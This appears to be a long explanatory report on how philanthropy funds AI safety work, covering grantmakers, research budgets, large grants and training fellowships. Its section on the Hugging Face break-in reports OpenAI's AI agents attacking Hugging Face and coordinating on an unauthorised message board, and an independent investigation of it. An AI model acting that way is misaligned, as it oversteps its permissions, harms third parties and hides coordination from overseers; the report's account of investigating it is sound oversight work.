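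Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026, opens the S-process to any funder who gives away at least $100,000 a year. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) planned a round every three months, with the first recommendations due by 23 October. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise and don't have to attend meetings, but Habryka still asks new evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each round. Specialisation should improve evaluators' judgements of the applications they read, but it risks leaving some applications without a close reading.

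### Small grants and regrantors

Individuals and new projects often need less money than these procedures were designed for. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's public records listed 226 grants related to AI and catastrophic risk, averaging about $1.8 million each. Manifund made 234 grants that year, averaging roughly $26,000 each and totalling about $6 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) traditionally made grants of between $5,000 and $200,000, for instance to support someone between a degree and a research job. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, judges grants by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a project with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good is worth more than one that is certain to do 5. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* says that grantmakers may not calculate this explicitly for every grant. A careful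 estimate could sometimes cost more than the grant itself.

Manifund publishes its proposals, so outsiders can read them and object. Some of its money passes through regrantors, people who receive a budget from a donor and spend it on their own judgement. A regrantor who already knows an applicant can approve a grant within days, without having to convince a committee. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, started making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026.

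Regrantors are quick because they check less. They may favour friends, and a regrantor acting alone can fund something that most other people in the field think harmful. At Lightcone Commons, if a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round's evaluators also support it, the first $10,000 of the evaluators' money goes back into the regrantor's budget. The grantee gets paid early, and regrantors are rewarded for good judgement, because those whose choices the evaluators endorse can make more grants. But this also gives regrantors a reason to back whatever the evaluators are likely to approve, which may discourage them from funding the unusual projects that regranting is good at finding.

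Speed also depends on whether a fund has people to assess applications. In mid-2026 applicants to the LTFF faced possible delays while it became the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons imported some of its pending applications, so those applicants could be considered again without filling in a new form. Small-grant programmes can also receive far more applications than they can assess. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants for a programme that isn't limited to AI. The organisers turned down some good ideas because they couldn't look into them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them.

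### Advice for wealthy donors

Donor advisers serve people with several million dollars to give who may not want a fund to decide for them but may have little time to study the field. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs a giving strategy with each major donor, looks for suitable projects and recommends grants, which the donor accepts or rejects. Longview also runs its own funds, including one for frontier AI, for donors willing to let its staff choose. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024.

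Founders Pledge works with entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they make when they sell their companies. It advises them on where to give and can handle the donation. For example, in 2025 SFF listed an American arm of Founders Pledge as the charity to receive the $565,000 it recommended for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Pledges become donations only when founders sell, and the money goes to many causes, so the total pledged is a poor guide to how much reaches AI safety.

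Both advisers have traditionally given advice for free and raised separate donations to pay their staff. They therefore earn no commission on large gifts, but they depend on the donors who cover their costs. Lightcone Commons charges 2% of a grant for the evaluator who recommended it and 3% for the platform, with discounts for large funders. An evaluator whose recommendations attract $5 million could earn $100,000. This may attract capable people who wouldn't work unpaid. However, it also pays evaluators for persuading funders, who can't easily tell whether an evaluator has good judgement.

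Coefficient Giving also advises outside donors. Its *Custom grant portfolios* argues that finding and checking grantees can take an individual donor too much time, and offers the results of more than 5,000 formal investigations. A partner can contribute to all the grants in an area or choose among them. This is efficient because the staff have already done the research. But if the next generation of AI donors all use its advice, the field will have more sources of money without more independent opinions about where it should go.

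### What can a small donor do?

A person with $2,000 to give can't investigate 200 organisations, but may know something that large funders don't. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) mainly advises donors to use this local knowledge. They may know a capable researcher who needs three months' rent, or an odd project that fits nobody's funding criteria. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing some good proposals so that its staff can concentrate on its most important bets. A friend or colleague of the recipient might need only ten minutes to consider a gift that would take those staff a day.

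Local knowledge also protects donors against adverse selection. The best-known good projects have probably found funding already, so an organisation that is still asking for money may be one that better-informed funders have rejected. A donor has less reason to worry if they can explain why those funders didn't support it, for instance because they had never heard of it. Mowshowitz also recommends unconditional grants to individuals with a good record, because repeatedly applying for money distracts them and pushes them towards work that is easy to explain to funders. A large funder would find such grants hard to defend to anyone who doesn't know the recipient.

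Donors without local knowledge can still use what the large funders publish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates the allocation of another $5 million or $15 million based on the evaluators' curves. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 more in the $5 million simulation and $1.21 million more in the $15 million one.

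Donors can also give to organisations that have a matching pledge from SFF. Under a one-to-one pledge, a $1,000 gift releases $1,000 from Tallinn. The gain is smaller if he would otherwise give that money to something nearly as good. If his next-best grant would do 80% as much good per dollar, the match adds the equivalent of $200. Recipients also gain some independence from having more donors, which is one of SFF's reasons for the programme.

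The main reasons to defer to a fund are that it saves donors time and has more information than they do. Habryka suggests that a funder on his platform spend about 10 hours choosing evaluators to follow, or about 50 choosing organisations directly. For someone giving $100,000, the evaluators' 2% fee comes to $2,000, or $50 for each of the 40 hours saved. For someone giving $1,000, even the 10 hours would be hard to justify. Fund staff can also compare many applications and hear confidential information that donors can't get.

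However, a fund's staff may not share the donor's view of what is worth doing. They may disagree about advocacy, for example, because people who agree about the risk disagree sharply about which laws would reduce it. If many donors defer to the same few experts, those experts' mistakes are also repeated across the field. And extra money does little good if a fund's staff have no time to find more grants.

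A donor who gives directly to an organisation may fill a funding gap that Coefficient Giving would have filled anyway. The donation then in effect goes to Coefficient Giving's next-best project. Donors can try to avoid this by supporting only work that nobody else will fund. Mowshowitz objects that when every donor does this, organisations learn to put their most valuable work at risk to attract money, and those that budget prudently get less. His objection has some force for large donors, because grantees notice their habits, but one person's $1,000 is unlikely to change how an organisation budgets.

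A fund is probably the better choice for most small donors without inside knowledge, provided they can see how it spends the money. SFF publishes the amount it recommends for each organisation. By mid-2026 the LTFF had not published a grant report for a long time, so donors had little recent evidence for judging its successor.

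## What does research funding pay for?

A grant for technical research mainly pays for salaries and computing, with smaller sums for offices, travel and outside help. FAR.AI is a useful example because it does its own research, runs events and passes some money on to other researchers. It spent $8.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica, an American news organisation that publishes non-profits' tax filings. The spending breakdown below comes from Siviq, another site with data from these filings, and adds up to the same total.

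| Item | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $2.26 million | 26% |
| Information technology | $1.93 million | 22% |
| Grants to others, all abroad | $1.46 million | 17% |
| Outside services | $0.97 million | 11% |
| Travel | $0.58 million | 7% |
| Offices | $0.52 million | 6% |
| Everything else | $0.89 million | 10% |

Most of the information technology line is probably for rented computing, since laptops and software for a small staff would cost far less. Some of the money for outside services may go to researchers who work as contractors, in which case FAR.AI spends more on people than the first line shows.

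FAR.AI spent about $7.1 million in 2024, excluding grants to others. It had 15 researchers when it announced its expansion in January 2026, so it spent roughly $480,000 per researcher per year. This estimate is loose because the number of researchers in 2024 may have been different, and the spending includes workshops and a shared office in Berkeley. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, according to its impact report (Epoch AI (2026)), or about $240,000 per employee. Much of its work is collecting data and writing reports, which needs less computing than experiments on AI models.

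### Pay, computing and security

Pay at these organisations is high for non-profits but low for the AI industry. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR spent half of its $8.2 million budget for 2024 on pay. The technical staff named in its filing earned between about $145,000 and $270,000. At Redwood Research, the chief executive earned $272,000 and the chief scientist $315,000, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Safety staff at the big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year.

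The pay gap between AI companies and safety organisations affects how much research a donation can buy. METR's founder wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising partly limits its hiring, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries. Suppose an organisation spends half its budget on pay and then doubles everyone's pay. Each researcher now costs 50% more, so the organisation can employ a third fewer of them on the same budget. The raise is worthwhile only if the people it attracts or keeps are at least one and a half times as productive as those the organisation would otherwise have had.

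Research funding pays for two main kinds of computing. Researchers rent specialised chips to train and study small or medium-sized models, and they pay AI companies by the token, a unit of text, to use the most advanced models. Token costs can grow quickly when researchers let AI systems write code and run experiments for them.

Security is a newer expense. AI companies are keeping some of their best models from the public for long periods, and Resolution expects them to refuse access to outside researchers who can't protect the models properly. This favours large organisations, because a security team that costs $2 million a year adds $200,000 per person in a group of ten but $25,000 per person in a group of eighty.

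### Four large grants

In 2024, 68% of the $28 million then on record in Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants went to evaluations of AI systems and to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, according to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. The 2026 grant to Resolution is nearly six times that total and pays for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

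Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. The announcement gives no end date for the grant, but if Resolution spends all of it over three years and averages 60 staff, it would spend about $890,000 a year per staff member, nearly twice the FAR.AI estimate. Computing would account for much of the difference, because Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research. Its pay is also well above non-profit and academic norms, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer.

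AI companies mostly test a model, find bad behaviour and train it away, which gives limited grounds for trusting the model in situations the tests didn't cover. Resolution hopes to provide stronger grounds by proving, under stated assumptions, that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour sufficiently rare, given enough training and data. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find mistakes. A proof that honest argument is the best strategy would be useless if ordinary training never led the systems to that strategy, so Resolution wants specialists in learning theory, who study what training produces, to work alongside specialists in debate.

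Resolution doesn't expect to prove such guarantees for real neural networks, and it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to work. It also doubts that automation will succeed in time. The grant therefore pays people with good records elsewhere to try several approaches, each unlikely to succeed. Resolution's founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a small research non-profit, but Resolution is too new to have produced much.

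Redwood is older, but it hasn't grown steadily. It studies how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if their aims are bad. Its early funding included four grants worth $9.42 million, recorded by Open Philanthropy, and then $10.7 million over 18 months. Redwood spent $12.6 million in 2023 and $2.9 million in 2024, after several technical staff had left. It took in only $22,060 in 2024, so it relied on savings. Coefficient Giving then gave it $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) and, in 2026, more than $70 million to cover two years.

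The newest grant alone comes to about $35 million a year, twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. Coefficient Giving credits Redwood with pioneering several important lines of research, and a group that did this on a small budget may well deserve a larger one. But its record gives little evidence of whether it can manage an organisation many times the size. Redwood also depends on a few people. Coefficient Giving described Ryan Greenblatt as Redwood's chief scientist when it announced the grant, but METR now lists him among its technical staff. He had already worked for METR under contract, so the listing may not mean that he has left Redwood.

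Epoch AI's output is the easiest to count. In 2025 it published 14 reports and papers, 38 short data studies and 40 newsletter issues. It also opened four public databases, including one that tracks the construction of large data centres using satellite images and permits, and created an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of AI capability. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several think tanks told Epoch that they used its work.

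Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI is $68 million over three years. In January 2026 Epoch was trying to raise only $3 million and said it could productively use another $10 million. Epoch's *Our funding* lists the first $22.7 million of the grant under October 2026. This is almost exactly a third of the total, so it is probably the first yearly payment, and it is about four and a half times what Epoch spent in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects Epoch to roughly triple its capacity, expand its data and benchmark work and start new programmes on the economics of AI. If that means three times the 2025 staff, the grant provides $360,000 per person per year, about 50% more than Epoch spent per person in 2025.

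Some of Epoch's work also becomes outdated quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of 50 research-level mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned, was meant to stay difficult. By January 2026, AI models had collectively solved 17 of its 48 private problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch considered the tier saturated. Donors who want to measure the best models need to keep paying for new tests.

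FAR.AI raised "over $30 million" from several funders. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records that Coefficient Giving provided $28.7 million of this, to be spent over three years. With the money, FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold three workshops a year instead of two. Some of its past research showed that even superhuman AI systems can have critical vulnerabilities.

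At $480,000 per researcher, a staff of 30 would cost about $14.4 million a year. Coefficient Giving's grant provides $9.6 million a year, so FAR.AI would need almost $5 million more each year from its savings, other funders or paid work. A three-year grant can make an organisation more dependent on donors, because the organisation uses it to hire people whom it will have to keep paying.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

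Donations also pay for work that companies have little reason to commission and governments aren't yet ready to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The public had accounts from the companies involved but no independent investigation.

Two METR researchers and Greenblatt then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. In August they published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI (noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*).

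The investigation was probably cheap. Three people who each cost $500,000 a year, working full-time for two months, would cost $250,000. Donors had spent more earlier, by keeping people with the necessary skills employed before anyone knew an investigation would be needed. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He leads Redwood's main funder, so he has an interest in saying so, but the accounts show that contributions made up 99.7% of METR's revenue in 2024 and 99.4% of Redwood's in 2022. Without donations, OpenAI could still have hired a commercial security firm, but that firm would have depended on OpenAI for its fee.

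Six days is too short to work out why the agents behaved as they did. METR has since said that a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months. It would also cost more and require much deeper access to the company.

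Among these organisations, METR has the strictest public rule about money from AI companies. It says it has never accepted funding from them, and its donation page, *Why donate?*, rules out gifts from employees of the leading ones. METR does use a large amount of free computing from AI companies. Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. *We are committed to transparency* explains that FAR.AI charges companies for consulting so that donors don't subsidise them.

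### Grants to universities

University researchers usually receive much smaller sums because their universities pay most of their salaries and provide offices. Schmidt Sciences runs a $10 million programme for this kind of research. It also backs the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round.

Staff at UK AISI judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and another board then assessed the full proposals. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 60 succeeded, at most 7.5% of applicants. An equal split of the fund's £27 million would give each £450,000, but the fund plans more rounds, so the average award is probably lower.

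The Canadian awards are even smaller. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four projects receive $165,000 each for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars, plus computing and a possible second year. One will adapt statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often a language model fails when the failures are too infrequent for ordinary testing to find. Another will study whether corrective training after release can reliably remove bad behaviour.

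One Resolution employee might cost as much per year as five of these projects. The university grants bring in economists, physicists and statisticians who might never join a safety organisation, and 60 projects are unlikely to all share the same mistaken assumption. But academics also teach, and they rarely have engineers or much computing power. Resolution argues that if superintelligence is only a few years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will have few chances to build on each other's work. The case for the larger grant therefore depends heavily on short timelines. If superintelligence were twenty years away, a donor would have good reason to fund many more academics first.

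OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wants to support ideas from outside the leading companies.

### Does safety research make AI more dangerous?

The main objection to this spending is that safety research can also make AI systems more capable or easier to sell. Companies then earn more, attract more investment and build dangerous systems sooner. Critics usually point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Resolution calls today's primary alignment technique.

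In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second. This makes the first model more likely to follow instructions and less likely to produce abuse, both of which paying customers also want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people preferred a model trained this way to GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT.

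Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, helped establish RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind. FAR.AI hopes its own research will prove as transformative as RLHF.

Paul Christiano, who also helped develop the technique, replied to the objection in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, would have given companies most of the same commercial benefit, and that someone was more certain to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. He also argued that researchers needed to try basic methods before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people can't check.

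The effects of early work on RLHF should be compared with what companies would have done without the safety researchers, and companies had a strong incentive to make their chatbots useful. This comparison reduces both the blame and the credit that safety researchers deserve. If companies would have developed RLHF a year later anyway, the donors who paid for the early work bought at most an extra year of its benefits and harms.

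The value of such research also depends on how much it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. Suppose each extra year before they arrive would let other people reduce the risk of disaster by one percentage point, and a project reduces the risk by a tenth of a point. The project does more good than harm if it brings those systems forward by less than a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Few projects could speed up the whole industry by that much. A widely used technique might, and the large sums now going into automated research make another such technique more likely.

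Several current grants carry some of this risk. One Alignment Project grant pays for a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and the researchers will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused.

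Donors could respond by funding only work with no commercial value. They would avoid paying for what companies will do anyway, but they would also give up one of the easiest ways to get safety methods adopted. Companies adopted RLHF quickly because it improved their products. A safety method that makes a model slower or more expensive may need a law or a public scandal before anyone uses it. Investigations like the one at OpenAI offer a much better trade-off, because the public learns a lot about the risk and the company gets comparatively little that it can sell.

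### How can a donor tell whether research worked?

The disaster that these grants are meant to prevent hasn't happened, but that is very weak evidence that they work. Suppose the risk is 1% a year without the research and 0.5% with it. The chance of avoiding disaster for ten years is then about 90% without the research and 95% with it, so ten years of safety would hardly help a donor distinguish research that halved the risk from research that did nothing.

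Donors have to look at earlier steps, such as whether the research told people something they didn't know. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, a trend that can be checked against later measurements. It also ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools were helping them. Both results were useful even to people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI.

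It is much harder to establish whether anyone acted differently because of the research. Epoch counts 107 notable mentions in media and reports for 2025, but a mention doesn't show that a decision changed. Its testimonials are slightly better evidence. In one, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says Epoch's reports often supplied numbers for an analysis of when transformative AI might arrive, a question that matters greatly to his organisation's strategy. He later helped recommend the $68 million grant. This is good evidence that the funder finds Epoch useful, but it isn't an independent assessment of Epoch's value.

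Resolution says it will look for obstacles that show alignment is difficult as well as for methods that work, and it stays outside the AI companies partly so that it can warn people loudly. A convincing demonstration that current methods can't control a superintelligence might reduce the risk more than another modest improvement to those methods, if it persuaded companies or governments to stop. But an organisation that counts both solutions and obstacles as successes can call almost any outcome a success.

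Clear targets set in advance would help donors judge whether research has succeeded. FAR.AI aims for "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, but without a definition of a breakthrough, nobody can tell whether it has missed that target. The conditions on Resolution's extra $52 million concern hiring and computing, so Resolution could meet them without learning anything about alignment. A better condition would be a specific result that the researchers expect within two years, with outside experts judging whether they have achieved it. Such targets can push researchers towards projects that are easy to measure and likely to succeed, so they suit the second half of a large grant better than the first.

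## How do grants and advice try to bring in more researchers?

Many research organisations now have the money to grow, so they need people to hire. A team at Coefficient Giving pays for courses, student groups, fellowships and career advice, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, a member of the team, defends this spending in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). Bergal argues that if you spend some time getting an equally talented friend to make a career of research, instead of doing research yourself, you add almost a whole career of research.

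The argument fails if such friends are hard to persuade, or if they would have joined the field anyway. Bergal thinks fairly simple programmes reliably change what people work on. She has an obvious interest in this view, but she also used to work on technical grants. In 2021 she judged the capacity-building team several times as valuable as the technical team, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical projects have improved a lot since then, but still considers capacity building badly underrated.

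### From first interest to a research job

In Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university, in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines smarter than people. He trained in machine learning, and in 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for his first AI safety research, alongside his PhD. The next year he interrupted the PhD to join MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. There he concluded that deceptive AI systems were the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for them, so he founded Apollo Research to run such tests. Donors pay for each of these steps, and for several others that he skipped.

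Introductory courses are a common first step. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, because its founders wanted to work on AI safety and couldn't find where to start. It has since trained over 7,000 people in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. An early run of its alignment course drew 450 applications, offered 342 places and cost £440 per student. Only 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. BlueDot suggests that graduates of its current course, *Technical AI Safety*, go on to fellowships, policy jobs, a short project with an expert, or BlueDot's own incubator for new organisations.

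80,000 Hours publishes career guides, runs a job board and sometimes suggests candidates to employers. Advice like this is most useful to people who already have skills but don't know where to use them.

Student groups run reading groups and retreats, where students learn about AI safety and meet researchers. One Harvard student in Bergal's essay met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, applied to MATS, and has worked at Redwood ever since. Open Philanthropy used to fund most university AI safety groups directly, but handed this work to Kairos, a field-building organisation founded in 2024. *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* (Kairos, 2026) reports that its programme for group organisers has grown from 15 people a semester to over 100. Kairos also runs workshops, each for about 30 people who know the arguments but haven't yet changed jobs.

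The next step is usually supervised practice. ML4Good (2026) runs bootcamps of about nine days for groups of around 20, costing roughly €1,500 per participant. Kairos runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme in which mentors supervise three-month projects. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Full-time fellowships such as MATS are much harder to get into and often lead directly to a job.

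Career-change grants cover living costs while someone studies or finishes a project. They may speed up career changes more than they cause them. One contributor to Bergal's essay says a Coefficient Giving grant and a governance fellowship helped them start their career much faster, but thinks they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway.

Some people on this path end up founding an organisation. Kairos plans to open an incubator in early 2027, mainly for founders of non-technical projects. It knows of several incubators already in the field, but thinks they don't give these founders enough help.

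### How many people work on AI safety?

The fullest public count, from September 2025, put the AI safety workforce at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The compiler used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many staff worked on AI safety.

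This method overcounts some groups and undercounts others. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre where a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. But it lists only 10 at a Berkeley centre where a researcher estimated 18, and it misses many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research under another name. The omissions are probably larger than the double counting.

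The number of technical workers grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, doubling roughly every three and a half years. The same compiler had estimated 400 workers in total for 2022. Reaching 1,100 in 2025 would mean growth of about 40% a year, but the later list is more thorough, so the field may have grown more slowly.

A newer estimate is higher but much rougher. In an interview that BlueDot Impact (2026) published in October, its co-founder Dewi Erwan said that "something like two to three thousand" people work full-time to make AI go well. If both figures were right and measured the same thing, the field would have roughly doubled or nearly tripled in 13 months. It probably did grow quickly, but "make AI go well" is also a looser description than the one used for the 2025 count. Either way, the number of people has grown more slowly than philanthropic commitments, which will have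 roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026.

### What drew people in?

Open Philanthropy surveyed people in or close to the field in 2020 and 2023. In the second survey, it asked respondents to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. Among the 329 respondents, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. Another influence, named by 11%, was the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk.

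Only 2% named MATS, and 2% named BlueDot's online course. Both were only a couple of years old at the time of the survey, so these figures are weak evidence of their influence now. The survey also covered people who work on other global catastrophes, such as pandemics.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses the survey to argue that AI safety would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment. That is probably true, but the survey can't show how much less. It covers only people who entered the field, not those who attended the same groups and went elsewhere. Respondents may also name the conference where they decided to join, even if they would otherwise have decided at the next one. The most useful result is the ranking, in which student groups came first.

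### What does an extra researcher cost?

A donor needs three numbers besides the cost of a programme:

> **Cost per added researcher** = programme cost ÷ (participants × share who stay in the field × share who would not otherwise have entered)

MATS is a good example because it publishes more than most programmes. Its summer 2026 round had about 2,200 applicants, about 120 offers and around 100 mentors (MATS, 2026). Language models screened and scored applications before the mentors ranked the remaining candidates. The only cost figure, $27,000 per fellow, comes from a secondary source, Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*. That seems low for three months of stipends, computing and staff, so the table also includes an invented figure of $80,000.

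MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. At that rate, 96 people from a group of 120 would do so.

| Share who would not otherwise have entered | Researchers added | Cost each, at $27,000 per fellow | Cost each, at $80,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | $67,500 | $200,000 |
| 25% | 24 | $135,000 | $400,000 |
| 10% | 9.6 | $337,500 | $1,000,000 |

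If the last share is 10% rather than 50%, each added researcher costs five times as much, or $337,500. That is still less than FAR.AI spends per researcher in a year. If MATS really costs $27,000 per fellow, finding researchers is cheap compared with employing them. The programme would then be worthwhile even on pessimistic assumptions, provided somebody can pay and supervise the researchers it adds.

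The 80% figure is uncertain. It comes from MATS, whose alumni had to pass a very selective process before they received any help from the programme. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, but only 46% of alumni had replied, and the 78% included people doing independent research. MATS acknowledges that successful alumni are more likely to answer such surveys. Its table from a later survey is hard to interpret, because it lists 94% of the most recent group of alumni at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the columns can't both show where people mainly work.

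In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and also found that around 80% were still in AI safety. Because he used profiles, his result doesn't depend on who chose to answer a survey. But he had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and the profiles include people who were still on a fellowship.

BlueDot's figures are harder to use. It claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define an impactful role. Taken at face value, that claim and the £440 cost from the early course imply a cost of £3,520 per added person if half of the graduates who land these roles would not otherwise have entered the field, or £17,600 if only a tenth would not have. The two inputs come from different years and probably from different courses, so these results do little more than illustrate how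 cheap an online course can be.

Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* is one of the few attempts by outsiders to estimate how many researchers a programme adds and how much each one costs. AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, commissioned the assessment. Arb concluded that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. These figures depend on Arb's judgement of what participants would have done without the camp, and Arb warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety.

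### Would they have come anyway?

Nobody knows which row of the MATS table is right. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison between participants and similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave its full cost per outcome.

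MATS's 2024 alumni survey gives mixed evidence about how much difference the programme makes. 78% said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. But 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen would often have found another way into the field.

The later survey asked how MATS had helped. The most common answer was better research skills (32 respondents), but many also chose a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills improve a person's work, whereas a stronger résumé may only help them get a job ahead of somebody else. Thomas-Walters notes that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person wouldn't have got there anyway and the employer couldn't have hired someone equally good. The formula above leaves out the second condition. If employers could have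 filled half of the jobs equally well, every cost in the table would double.

She proposes a cheap study using the scores that programmes already give their applicants. The people just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally able, so a researcher could check how many in each group work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. If 60% of those who just got in did, compared with 45% of those who just missed, the programme would have raised the share by 15 percentage points. At $27,000 per fellow, that would be $180,000 per additional researcher.

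Such a study would need to pool data from several programmes, because each one is small. Many rejected applicants join a similar fellowship, so a small gap between accepted and rejected applicants might only show that fellowships can replace each other. The study would also reveal little about the best participants, who may account for most of the benefit. Thomas-Walters replies that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She is probably right that they depend less on any one programme, but MATS may still have changed what some of them did. Hobbhahn, for example, says that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS.

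Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, responded that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety faster, and that Coefficient Giving has investigated its impact in detail without publishing the results. Starting sooner can matter a lot if time is short. Suppose research can help for only three more years, a tenth of the 96 fellows who stay are new to the field, and MATS gets the others in three months earlier. The new people would add 29 years of research, and the earlier starts would add 22. If research could help for thirty more years, the new people would add 288 years and the earlier starts still only 22. However, a fellowship also takes three months, and some fellows could have spent that time in a job.

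An unpublished investigation may have reassured the funder, but it can't help other donors. The study Thomas-Walters suggests wouldn't slow anything down, because it uses applications that programmes have already scored. The programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the data. After reading her audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

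The answer matters more as the grants grow. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, most of which it ran with a staff of three. To match the $337,500 per person in the last row of the table, it would have to bring in about 148 people in those two years who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. That looks possible given how many people apply, but the 80 counted so far include an unknown number who would have entered anyway.

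### Are there enough mentors and jobs?

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The whole field may employ about that many people. Some fellows do more than one programme, and some will go back to university, but the field can't hire all the rest at once.

The field also can't properly supervise 2,000 to 2,500 fellows. MATS has five mentors for every six fellows. At that ratio, they would need about 1,700 to 2,100 mentors, which is most of the people in the field. Other programmes therefore have to give each fellow less attention or rely on less experienced mentors.

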